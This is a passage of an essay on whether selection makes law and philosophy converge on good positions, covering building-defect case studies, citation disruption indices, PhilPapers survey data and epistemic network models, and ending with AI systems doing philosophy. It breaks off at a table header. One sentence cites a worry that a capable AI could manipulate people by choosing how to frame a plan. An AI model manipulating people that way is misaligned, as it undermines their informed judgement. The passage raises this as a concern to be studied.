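Courts made exceptions in 37 percent of the decisions overall. The rate fell through the 1970s and 1980s, reached its lowest point in the early 1990s and then rose. Idiosyncratic exceptions also fell, to about 10 percent of decisions in the mid-1990s, and then became more common again. The law therefore did not converge on either the strict or the middle version of the rule.

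Niblett and colleagues remark that "had this paper been written a decade ago", they would have concluded that the law had converged. A researcher in 1995 would have had 25 years of decisions from dozens of independent courts, nearly all moving the same way, and a respectable theory that predicted the movement. The conclusion would have been wrong within a few years, although nothing important had changed in the building industry. Whether a doctrine looks settled can therefore depend on when the record ends. New York's rule on animals would also have looked settled to someone writing in 2010.

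The remark applies to their own result too, since the rise after 1995 may have been as temporary as the fall before it. The evidence for the rise is also weaker than the evidence that courts disagree. The whole period had only 57 idiosyncratic decisions, and chance alone would produce a trend as strong as the one after 1995 about 7 percent of the time if there were no real trend. Starting the count at the low point makes a rise easier to find. When Niblett and colleagues counted all exceptions together, the statistical evidence for the rise was stronger.

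The early fall was probably real and may have been steeper than it looks. The search found only cases that mentioned economic loss, so it missed early decisions in which owners recovered their money and nobody raised the rule.

Some of the later rise in accepted exceptions came from a change in what plaintiffs alleged. From the mid-1980s they alleged negligence less often, and fraud and misrepresentation, which the rule doesn't block so easily, more often. Lawyers were working around the rule instead of getting it replaced, which the selection models don't account for. The change in pleading doesn't explain the rise in idiosyncratic exceptions, which happened because courts adopted ideas that other courts had already considered and rejected.

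### The same window in Colorado and Utah

In Colorado a builder owes homeowners a duty of care that doesn't depend on any contract. In a very similar case in neighboring Utah, a court found no such duty. Virginia protects builders from such claims, while its neighbors West Virginia and Maryland sometimes allow them. Among the five states with the most cases, California's courts made exceptions in 53 percent of decisions and New York's in 16 percent. Niblett and colleagues found that neither region, economic growth, the way states choose judges nor the judges' politics explained such differences.

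This counts against the claim that the law settles on the same rule wherever it starts. Building a house in Denver is similar enough to building one in Salt Lake City that the same law could serve both. The states could also read one another's opinions, which should have made their rules more alike. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the rule in a shipping case that didn't bind state courts on building disputes. Of the later state decisions that cited it, 76 percent denied recovery, against 63 percent of those that didn't. That gap may not reflect the Court's influence, because a judge who had already decided to rule for the builder had good reason to cite the case. Citations also became rarer after the early 1990s.

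Some of the results are more favorable to the common law. The first ten decisions in a state were more likely than later ones to make idiosyncratic exceptions. In the five busiest states, courts made them in under 7 percent of decisions, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. Courts seem to make fewer of these exceptions as they gain experience, as Cardozo would have expected. But experience doesn't eliminate the exceptions, since about three-quarters of those made after 1997 came from states that had decided ten or more cases.

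Sympathy may partly explain the idiosyncratic exceptions. Courts made them in 18 percent of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, faced a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, but in only 7 percent of cases where both sides were strong. Oddly, the rate was also 18 percent when the plaintiff was strong and the defendant weak, though there were only 34 such cases.

### How much the study refutes

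Someone who believes the common law is efficient could argue that the Colorado and Utah courts were both right, given facts that their opinions don't mention. Niblett and colleagues admit that no data of their kind could refute this. But they note that dissents were about twice as common when a court made an idiosyncratic exception as when it made an accepted one. If hidden facts had justified the idiosyncratic exceptions, the other judges, who knew the same facts, should have agreed more often.

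That point is fair but minor, because it rests on 11 dissents in one group and 10 in the other, and judges also dissent from good new rules, as Chief Judge Bartlett did in *MacPherson*. A better objection is that the broad view makes the claim empty in the way described at the start, since any decision counts as evidence that it suited the facts. To defend the broad view, someone would have to name a relevant difference beforehand, such as soil that cracks foundations, and show that states with such soil are the ones that hold builders liable.

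The study's results are strong evidence against Posner's general claim that commercial law is efficient or becoming so, but weaker evidence against Rubin's model of selective litigation. Niblett and colleagues chose construction because they expected pressure for efficiency to be strongest in business. Rubin's argument suggests the opposite, because he had in mind losses that people can't bargain over. Builders and owners can bargain, so few of them would pay to fight a bad rule about windows. A comparable study of collisions between strangers would be a better test of his model.

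The idea that the law drifts toward favoring repeat players doesn't fit well either. Builders, manufacturers and their insurers expect many more lawsuits than a homeowner does, so exceptions should have kept getting rarer, but they did so only until the early 1990s.

### Four million opinions

Computers can't yet reliably judge whether four million opinions made the law better, but they can easily count which opinions cite which. *When Common Law Ages* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for 3,976,542 American opinions issued between 1800 and 2000. It uses the disruption index, a measure borrowed from research on science and patents. The index is based on the idea that when a decision breaks with the past, later judges cite it and stop citing the precedents it relied on.

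For any decision, let a be the number of later cases that cite it but none of its precedents, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the precedents. The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Suppose 100 later cases cite a decision, its precedents or both. If 50 cite only the decision, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the precedents, D is (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.30. D ranges from −1, when every later case cites both, to 1, when every later case cites only the decision.

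*Brown v. Board of Education* scores 0.33, while *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the segregation decision it rejected, scores 0.03. The gap is reassuring, because *Plessy* continued an existing line of cases and *Brown* ended one. The average for decisions in *Brown*'s year was only about 0.1. The average for all courts fell steeply during the nineteenth century, then more slowly in the twentieth. State and federal courts both followed this pattern, except that the federal average rose in the 1870s, after the Civil War, and the Supreme Court's rose several times in the late twentieth century.

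Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is the amount of precedent. The number of published cases has grown roughly as the population to the power 1.74, so when the population doubles, the number of cases more than triples. Judges with that much to read may prefer to follow established authorities, and changing one precedent may disturb many others. The second suggested cause is political division on the Supreme Court, which makes it harder for lower courts to predict which rulings will survive an appeal and so may make them more cautious.

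Neither explanation is secure. States with more accumulated cases had less disruptive decisions in the regression for the full two centuries, but the relationship disappeared in the regression for 1937 to 2000, which also included the justices' politics. The steepest part of the decline came long before 1937, when the measurements of political division begin, so political division can't explain it. The later regression is also puzzling. It reportedly adjusts for each year separately, but the measure of the justices' politics has a single value each year for every court in the country, so the adjustment should leave nothing for politics to explain. Lee and colleagues say that they found correlations, not causes.

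Part of the decline may come from the data. The collection contains only American cases, but judges in 1800 had few American cases to follow and relied heavily on English ones. An opinion that faithfully applied three English precedents and one from Massachusetts would appear to have a single predecessor. Later judges could cite the opinion without citing the Massachusetts case, so it might look disruptive even though it followed precedent. Lee and colleagues still found the decline with two other versions of the index, one that counts only the next twenty years of citations and one that leaves out c, but neither version adds the missing English cases.

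The kinds of cases also changed. At the Supreme Court, disputes classed as private action average 0.38 on the index, while free speech and other First Amendment cases average 0.04. The Court heard many more private action disputes in the nineteenth century, so its average could have fallen even if judges' habits had stayed the same. The collection also covers more than the common law, because it includes decisions about statutes and the Constitution, such as *Plessy* and *Brown*.

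### Two explanations for fewer breaks

Even if the decline is entirely real, we can't tell from it whether the law was getting better, because successful convergence and lock-in would both produce it. Judges would have had little reason to break with precedent if courts had found good rules for most problems by 1950, but they would have done so just as seldom if cascades or the weight of old cases had left them stuck with bad rules. Later opinions would cite the same long lines of authority in either case.

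Even the shape of the curve doesn't show whether the courts have settled on better rules. In the first example of Cooter and Kornhauser's model, if every rule is inefficient at the start, at first 15 percent change per period. This falls to 7.5 percent as the law improves, then stays there. Lee and colleagues found a similar decline and plateau, which in the model comes from selection working as the theory predicts. But a cascade would also produce a decline, whether or not the courts had settled on the right rule.

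A high disruption score doesn't show that a ruling improved the law either. Lee and colleagues name both *Brown* and *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, as landmark disruptive rulings. Few Americans who think *Brown* improved the law would judge whether disruption is good without also considering whether *Dobbs* improved it.

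Telling the two explanations apart requires some knowledge of the content of the rules. If courts had converged, states with similar conditions should have similar rules, and when judges still break with precedent, they should mostly be removing rules that work badly. If courts were locked in, states that started with different rules should still have different rules. The building cases look more like lock-in, but they concern only one rule in one industry, and the courts in those cases changed their positions too much to be locked in.

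### Agreement on aims and disagreement on details

Convergence and divergence may both be normal at different levels of the law. Levmore (2019), in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law*, argues that legal systems converge where efficiency and widely shared moral feelings favor the same rule, and diverge where several rules seem equally efficient or people's moral feelings differ. For example, every legal system discourages careless injury, but systems differ over whether to do so through negligence or strict liability, and over how to treat harm caused by a child or an insane person.

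Shared morality isn't enough to make laws converge. Nearly everyone agrees that people should save a stranger's life when they can do so safely. In France, someone who doesn't can go to prison for up to five years, while American law mostly imposes no duty on bystanders. Levmore attributes the difference to doubts about whether a legal duty would do any good, since it might lead people to avoid places where someone could need rescuing.

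He also offers an explanation for the spread of comparative negligence. When a careless driver injures someone who was also careless, a court can order full payment, partial payment (comparative negligence) or none. People who want full payment prefer partial payment to none, and people who want none prefer partial to full, so hardly anyone ranks partial payment last. That prevents a cycle in which the winning rule depends on the order of the cases. Courts should settle on a rule more easily when the choices run from one extreme to the other.

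The building cases fit Levmore's theory quite well, since courts followed the economic loss rule with its accepted exceptions 88 percent of the time and disagreed about the rest. But most things would fit the theory, because the line between basic aims and details is, as he concedes, partly a matter of taste. Legal systems also sometimes disagree on a basic question and agree on a detail. They differ on whether the owner of stolen goods or an innocent buyer should keep them, yet nearly all protect the buyer more if the seller had embezzled the goods instead of stealing them.

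Levmore doubts that the details will converge later as states learn from each other's experiments, because the effects of a detail are usually too small to measure. If a city moves a few police officers from cars to bicycles and crime falls, many other things could explain the drop. The selection argument is therefore limited, because courts and litigants can't eliminate a rule whose harm nobody can detect, although such a rule may not be doing much harm.

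### Comparing common-law countries with the rest

If judge-made law improves over time, countries that rely on it might have better law than civil-law countries, which rely mainly on comprehensive codes. Shleifer and other economists reported that countries with English legal roots had institutions more favorable to growth than countries with French legal roots.

Single doctrines can seem to support this. Someone who returns a lost dog without having heard about the reward usually can't claim it in a common-law country, but can under the German civil code. Suppose the dog is worth $1,000 to its owner and a stranger has a 20 percent chance of finding it by luck. A neighbor could add 50 percentage points to that chance by searching, but the search takes $400 worth of effort, so the neighbor won't search for a reward below $800. If the owner must also pay lucky strangers, offering $800 leaves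 the owner with $140 on average. Offering nothing leaves $200, so the owner offers nothing and nobody searches, even though a search would add $500 in expected value for $400 of effort. If lucky strangers can't claim, offering $800 leaves the owner with $300 on average, so the owner offers it and the neighbor searches. The common-law rule is better in this example, at least if lucky finders return dogs without being paid.

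Garoupa and Gómez Ligüerre (2011), in *The Syndrome of the Efficiency of the Common Law*, object that anyone can win this kind of argument by choosing which doctrines to compare. They pick four on which French law seems more efficient. One is a French principle that stops parties to a contract from suing each other in tort instead. It is close to the strict version of the economic loss rule, which American judges failed to agree on over thirty-five years. They think nobody has a theory that explains which doctrines to compare, and they don't conclude from their examples that French law is better.

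They also point out that the selection argument applies wherever judges make law, not only in England. French accident law is largely the work of judges, who built it on a few short articles of the 1804 code, so bad rules should attract lawsuits there too. And if selection leads to one efficient rule, it is hard to see why the common-law countries, which all began with English law, differ so much from one another. Garoupa and Gómez Ligüerre (2012), in *The Evolution of the Common Law and Efficiency*, trace some of these differences to local conditions as far back as the thirteen American colonies, and suggest that there may be no single efficient outcome. That may well be right, but without some account of the conditions it becomes the broad view again. Garoupa (2023), in *The Many Lives of the Efficiency of the Common Law Hypothesis*, adds that if the common law produced better rules, it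 would be puzzling that so many places keep a mixture of common and civil law.

Later comparisons measure the content of the law more carefully. *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses detailed coding of property and antitrust law in many countries. Countries with the same legal origins tended to have similar property law, but not similar antitrust law, which is much newer. This looks more like inheritance than selection, because if courts everywhere had been moving toward the best property rules for centuries, a country's legal origins should by now be a poor predictor of its rules.

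### What newer tests could add

Nothing outside the law changed in the building study, so it couldn't show how courts respond when the efficient rule changes. *AI and the law* (2024) mentions research by Fleck and Hanssen (2024) on a case where conditions did change. Under a rule called the benefit offset, a railroad that took part of someone's land could pay less if the new line made the rest more valuable. As the railways grew, the law shifted away from this rule. So law can follow economic change, but the new rule wasn't necessarily the efficient one, since landowners had an obvious interest in ending the old one.

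The same paper predicts that generative AI will increase the number of accident lawsuits and so, by Rubin's and Priest's reasoning, speed up the law's progress toward efficiency. More lawsuits may not have that effect, because in Rubin's own railroad example, cheap enough lawsuits made the good rule worth challenging too.

Language models may be more useful for testing the theory. Niblett and colleagues had to read hundreds of opinions to follow one rule, which is probably why so few people have repeated the exercise. In 2024, *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* noted that researchers studied the growth of precedents mainly through citations, and reported no known work applying language-processing models to the question. Models can now do this reading. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*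 (2026) describes a system that turned 4,555 rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice into accounts of the law on four provisions of the civil code. A legal expert who wasn't told which version of the system wrote each account gave the best one 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, structure and order. The system's main weakness was matching statements to the right cases, which would matter a good deal to anyone tracing how a rule changed.

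A similar system with better citations could code several hundred randomly chosen doctrines, which would address the complaint about cherry-picking. Researchers would still have to write down what counts as the better version of each rule before seeing which one survived. They would also read only the disputes that reached an appeals court, which in the earlier farm pond example means the twenty campsites and none of the eighty farmers who put up a fence.

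## Whether the selection argument carries over to philosophy

Rubin and Priest had lawsuits in mind, but their reasoning could apply to any subject in which people hold competing positions and can challenge them. In general form, the selection argument has five premises:

1. People take different positions on the same question.
2. A bad position imposes a cost on someone.
3. Someone who bears the cost can reopen the question.
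4. Reopening a question leads to a better position more often than to a worse one.
5. The new position stays in place until somebody has a reason to challenge it.

If all five assumptions are true, good positions should become more common. In law, the assumption that reopening favors better positions is sometimes unnecessary. In the railroad example, judges chose at random and the law still improved, because only the bad rule was costly enough to justify a lawsuit.

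In philosophy, a better position is one closer to the truth, so the selection argument carries over only if false positions hurt people who can argue against them. If people challenge true and false positions equally often, then by Cooter and Kornhauser's formula the long-run share of true positions equals the chance that a challenge ends with people accepting a true position. Selection does not raise that share, which depends only on how good philosophical arguments are.

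### Personal identity and the suffering of fish

A theory of personal identity is an account of what makes an adult the same person as a certain child forty years earlier. It might be a continuous chain of memories and character (the psychological view) or the life of a single organism (the biological view). Memories and organisms normally go together, so both views imply the same answers about who owes a debt or owns a house. So if one of the views is false, hardly anyone is worse off for believing it.

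So no victim will reopen the question. Philosophers reopen it all the time, but because it interests them and they can publish on it, which gives them as much reason to attack a true theory as a false one. A philosophical challenge also takes little more than the author's time, so philosophy is closer to the version of the railroad example in which lawsuits are cheap and the law switches back and forth.

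The two views differ on an imaginary machine that scans a traveler's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy from new matter somewhere else. On the psychological view the traveler survives, and on the biological view the traveler dies. If such machines existed, a mistake about identity could be fatal, but selection still might not correct it. Everyone who stepped out would remember stepping in and report a good trip, even if the biological view were true and every traveler had died. The people harmed would therefore be missing from the evidence, like the farmers who fenced off their ponds.

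The view that fish can't suffer is different, because if it is false, the harm is enormous. But the harm falls on fish, which can't object. People can argue for them, as public-interest lawyers do for clients who can't afford a lawsuit. If people wrongly believed that fish suffer, anglers and fish farmers, who can argue for themselves, would lose money.

Suppose that fish suffer, and that in each period advocates have a 5 percent chance of reopening the question if most people deny this, while the fishing industry has a 20 percent chance if most people accept it. If each challenge is equally likely to end either way, most people will deny that fish suffer 80 percent of the time in the long run. Even if four out of five challenges ended with most people accepting the true view, they would hold it only half the time.

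This example is probably too pessimistic about philosophers, since few of them have a financial interest in selling fish. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 65 percent of those who answered thought that some fish are conscious and 15 percent rejected the idea. About 45 percent thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. Philosophers can evidently take the side of creatures that can't argue, but they must be moved by argument or sympathy, because they aren't harmed themselves if they get these questions wrong.

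The selection argument works better for questions where the people harmed by a false answer can speak up. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) suggests that philosophers may have reached consensus on whether all people are equal, and that this reflects a wider change in society. Those harmed by the old answer could organize, protest and eventually vote. If selection settled this question, much of that selection probably took place outside philosophy departments.

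### How philosophers drop a position, or don't

Philosophers mostly attack a position by finding a counterexample or an inconsistency. In the best-known case, from 1963, Edmund Gettier challenged the theory that knowledge is justified true belief by giving examples of justified true beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that the person knows the time.

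Chalmers cites the rejection of this theory as a case of large convergence. Yet in 2020, 24 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about it still accepted or leaned toward it. Some of them may have had a stricter idea of justification in mind. Either way, nobody in philosophy can end a theory the way a high court can end a rule throughout its jurisdiction with one opinion.

More often, a position survives by changing. Simple utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Critics point out that a surgeon could then be right to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. A utilitarian can accept this conclusion or move to a two-level theory, under which people should usually follow rules that lead to good consequences in general, such as not killing patients.

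Chalmers thinks philosophers disagree partly because they can easily avoid an argument's conclusion, though he believes a deeper explanation is still needed. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that almost nobody disputes, but an argument for a major philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can deny "without too much cost". Such arguments lead to what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side drops the cruder versions of its view and keeps the rest.

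Adding exceptions to a theory of ethics is much like distinguishing a precedent. But *Bard*'s exceptions made the rule awkward for judges to apply, which became a reason to overrule it. Hardly anyone has to apply a theory of ethics to many cases, so its defenders can go on adding exceptions.

Fashion also affects which views philosophers accept. In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterward, which Chalmers connects with Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65 percent of philosophers at leading departments accepted the distinction. The selection argument requires the profession to keep a correct result once it has one, and the profession didn't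 do that here, whichever side was right.

Careers are another influence. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that many philosophers spend years trying to publish papers on narrow questions, and very few people read them. A new objection is easier to publish than a paper saying that an old theory still seems right, so philosophers have a reason to keep questions open. Chalmers mentions a related suggestion, that philosophers gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, but he doubts that such incentives explain most of the difference between the fields.

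People who work on a question may also have strong views about it beforehand. In 2020, among philosophers who chose either theism or atheism, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded the specialists, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. If the second explanation accounts for most of the difference, the philosophers who most often reopen the question resemble Galanter's repeat players, because they have a lasting interest in one answer.

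Even the order of examples can matter, as it did for Hathaway's judges. The 2020 survey asked whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people toward one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among those who chose a definite answer, 89 percent would turn the trolley when the questions came in one order, and about 78 percent in the other. An order effect this strong seems unusual, since almost no other pair of questions in the survey produced one.

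### Philosophers' answers in 2009 and 2020

Chalmers and David Bourget ran both PhilPapers surveys. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 3,226 people took the first in November 2009, including 829 graduate students. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) bases its main analysis on the answers of 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, nearly half of those invited. The survey had thirty questions, each with two to four standard answers.

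The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed it. The fairest comparison with 2009 uses the 648 who worked at departments similar to the original ones. The table gives their answers to some of the central questions. On each question, the rest of the 648 gave another answer, chose more than one, were undecided or skipped it.

| Question | Answers | 2009 | 2020 |
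|---|---|---|---|
| Can we know about a world outside our minds? | Yes / skepticism | 82% / 5% | 83% / 4% |
| Is there a God? | No / yes | 73% / 15% | 74% / 13% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes / no, but we have free will | 59% / 14% | 63% / 13% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes / no | 57% / 27% | 57% / 26% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes / no | 56% / 28% | 60% / 26% |
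| What is the basis of ethics? | Duty / consequences / virtue | 26% / 24% / 18% | 23% / 21% / 18% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychology / biology | 34% / 17% | 37% / 15% |
| Would the traveler survive the teletransporter? | Yes / no | 36% / 31% | 36% / 34% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes / no | 41% / 35% | 38% / 38% |

The leading answer gained support on six of these nine questions, but always by less than four points. If each kept its pace, compatibilism about free will would reach 90 percent in about 80 years and physicalism about the mind in about 400. Samples of this size can easily shift by two or three points by chance, so these figures aren't forecasts. Eleven years is also a short time, and in the building cases even 25 years of steady movement proved misleading.

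Among philosophers who took both surveys, most answers shifted by less than two points. This suggests that philosophers rarely change their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out. If they do rarely change their minds, the profession's views change mainly when new people join it, and the views of new members depend on who trains and hires them as well as on who has the better argument.

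Chalmers concludes from the 2009 results and other evidence that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. By large convergence he means that agreement has increased over time as much as it has in mathematics and the natural sciences. In 2009 only one answer, that we can know about the external world, had more than 80 percent support. On 23 of the 30 questions, no answer reached 60 percent.

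Surveys from 1809 and 1909 would make a better test, but nobody ran any. Chalmers instead compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems in mathematics, and by Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has an answer that all philosophers accept.

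### Whether disagreement hides progress

Few philosophers accept the quick inference, spelled out in a post on OUPblog, that they make no progress because they can't agree. In 2020 only 4 percent said there was no philosophical progress, while 47 percent said there was a little and 42 percent said a lot.

One common reply is that people stop calling a question philosophical once researchers find a reliable way to answer it. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy. Suppose philosophers had a hundred open questions in 1800 and have since answered thirty, which now belong to other subjects. A survey of the remaining seventy would find disagreement everywhere and miss the thirty that were answered. Priest and Klein similarly argued that easy legal cases settle, so courts see mostly the uncertain ones.

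Chalmers accepts part of this reply. To allow for it, he measures convergence on the questions that philosophers considered big at the start of a period, not the ones they consider big now. But he thinks only a small share of the big questions of 1809 or 1909 left philosophy in this way. For instance, psychology became a science without settling how the mind relates to the body. The reply also doesn't explain why some questions left and others stayed. Chalmers considers several explanations, including that some questions have no objective answer and that some disputes are only about words. He thinks each is partly right but none is enough.

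Another reply is that ruling out bad positions is progress, even if nobody agrees on the right one. If a question has ten possible answers and philosophers eliminate six false ones, someone who picks at random from the rest has a one in four chance of being right instead of one in ten. This resembles Roe's view that selection in law removes the worst rules and leaves a range of tolerable ones.

The improvement is real if the true answer is on the list and survives. But the list also grows, because defenders answer each objection by inventing new versions of their theories. Chalmers finds that arguments eliminate views "only in small fragments at a time" and rarely eliminate a whole family, such as utilitarianism or dualism. He counts this as progress, along with a better understanding of how ideas depend on one another. This supports the claim that philosophy improves on average, but not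 that it settles.

### How sharing evidence can mislead a group

A group can also give up on the right answer too early, even when its evidence usually favors the truth. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows this with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his version, medical researchers know how well an old treatment works, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better, so only those who favor the new one produce evidence about it.

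Suppose four researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two most optimistic ones try it. It is better, but each gets an unlucky result that would have been one and a half times as likely if it were worse. If all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, and they all use the old treatment. Nobody then learns anything more about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56 percent and she would have kept using the new treatment.

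This differs from a cascade, in which courts go wrong because they can't see the evidence behind earlier rulings. Zollman's researchers see all the evidence collected so far and reason correctly from it, but they stop collecting more.

Zollman simulated groups in which everyone shares results with everyone else and groups arranged in a ring, in which each researcher shares only with two neighbors. Suppose the old treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. Ten researchers who share everything settle on the better treatment in about 89 percent of simulations, compared with 97 percent for ten in a ring. The ring takes longer to settle because good results spread slowly too.

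Researchers made a similar mistake about peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 an American doctor named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. Most researchers then gave up on the bacterial explanation for over twenty years, but Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that bacteria cause most of these ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

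Zollman extended the model in 2010 and found that stubbornness can also help, because researchers with strong initial beliefs keep testing a treatment after a few bad results. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Diversity helps when it lasts long enough for the group to test each option properly and then ends.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) later cast doubt on how often limited communication helps. It reports at least 10,000 runs of the model for each of many settings. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Large groups also did well however they communicated. With the treatments as close as in Zollman's simulations, a hundred researchers who shared everything found the better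 one 99 percent of the time in about 20 rounds, while a hundred in a ring always found it but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when inquiry is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. Even then, they think it is better for some researchers to keep testing the less popular option, or for everyone to demand more evidence before dropping it, neither of which requires anyone to ignore good data. Temporary diversity was valuable in all the models they discuss.

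Zollman now takes a similar view in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), reporting that there is no simple answer to whether more connections help a group, and that some ways of preserving diversity can split it into hostile camps. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) also warn that mechanisms that create diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

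Philosophy looks like hard inquiry in this sense, since few people specialize in any one question and rival theories are difficult to tell apart. But the model assumes that testing an option produces evidence that favors the truth on average. If opponents can always deny a premise, philosophical arguments may not favor the truth on average, and then no pattern of communication will help. Philosophers also exchange arguments instead of trial results. Zollman describes models of such exchanges by Borg and colleagues, in which the value of communication depends partly on whether people are willing to share arguments against their own positions.

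The surveys suggest that philosophers as a whole are in little danger of agreeing too soon. Their views are diverse, and on most of the big questions they have stayed that way. The danger Zollman describes is more serious within a school of thought, whose members have the same teachers and read the same journals. Quine's influence over graduate students may have led to premature agreement by discouraging people from working on the distinction he rejected.

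## Whether AI systems doing philosophy would converge or lock in early errors

Some philosophers want AI systems to do some of this work. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think that AI tools could change the field as much as the advent of writing did. Most of these systems are language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Different companies' models probably learn from much of the same writing, so they may resemble one school of thought more than a whole profession.

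### Plans for AI philosophers, and doubts about them

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for hope is that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so it could progress quickly. Another is that humans seem to have learned some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproducing, not for philosophy. The same ability might come with general intelligence in machines.

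Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation. This works as long as each generation can recognize better philosophy than it can produce. In the second plan, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers build systems that follow different rules of reasoning, such as how far to trust intuitions or how strongly to prefer simple theories. They see which system does best on questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics or forecasting, and then ask it about philosophy. If very different systems gave the same answer, Bentham's Bulldog would count that as evidence that the answer was true.

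Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes only for himself, is more worried in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He expects AI systems to meet many cases that human concepts don't clearly cover. For instance, a very capable system might know that people will approve of a plan if it is described one way and reject it if it is described another way. The system then can't just ask them to find out whether it is manipulating them. Carlsmith thinks advanced systems will probably be able to reason about such cases in ways people would endorse on reflection, and that the harder task is getting them to do it. He accepts that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and manage anyway, but he fears mistakes that become permanent, perhaps through early decisions about how to govern the world or settle space.

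In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suspects that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and why its methods work when they do. Judging by comparable fields, he thinks this could take decades, which is one reason he thinks a long pause in AI development may be necessary. His interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* covers whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

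Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that moral views would converge even with plenty of time for reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten meters in any direction are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. With AI advisers, people could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years. Disagreements that come from factual mistakes or bad logic should then shrink, but those that come from different starting points could grow. Even two people who came to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, could still disagree about which experiences are happiest, including many that nobody has had yet.

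Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect people to restrict the search. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. Each group could then use excellent reasoning to work out the consequences of its starting views.

The optimists and the doubters disagree mostly about whether good reasoning can correct a bad starting point. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that such reasoning may only make a view more coherent. In *Omychund*, greater coherence strengthened the case for excluding unbelievers.

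### Making challenges cheap

The best reason for optimism from the legal models is that AI makes it easy to challenge a bad position. *AI and the law* predicts for this reason that accident law will become efficient sooner. In the earlier dispute over $100,000, the victim sees a 70 percent chance of winning, the defendant puts the victim's chance at 50 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. They can settle for anything between $50,000 and $70,000. If AI cuts each side's costs to $8,000, the victim wants at least $62,000 and the defendant will pay at most $58,000, so they go to trial.

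AI also helps lawyers write more complete contracts, which prevents some disputes, so its net effect on contract and property law is unclear. Accident victims seldom have a contract with the person who injures them, so only the lower cost of a trial matters in their cases. The prediction also holds when the loser has to pay both sides' costs, but it is theoretical and not based on data from actual lawsuits.

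In a later article, *Hyperlaw*, the same economist is more cautious. Thompson (2026) predicts faster change in accident law but doesn't claim that it will be toward efficiency. He adds that overloaded courts might cancel the effect by raising fees or restricting who can sue. As evidence that lawyers are adopting AI, he cites a survey in which 40 percent of them worked in offices that used it, up from 22 percent a year before.

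Whether faster change is improvement depends on which positions people challenge. In Cooter and Kornhauser's formula, tripling the rate of challenges to both good and bad positions doesn't change the long-run share of good ones. But these rates are probabilities, so neither can exceed 100 percent. As challenges become very easy to make, both rates approach that limit and the difference between them disappears.

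The table compares two cases. In the earlier example, people challenge 30 percent of bad positions and 10 percent of good ones in each period. In the second case, AI systems challenge 90 percent of bad positions and 80 percent of good ones in each period.

| Chance that the judge picks the better position | Long-run share of good positions, few challenges | Long-run share of good positions, nearly everything reargued |
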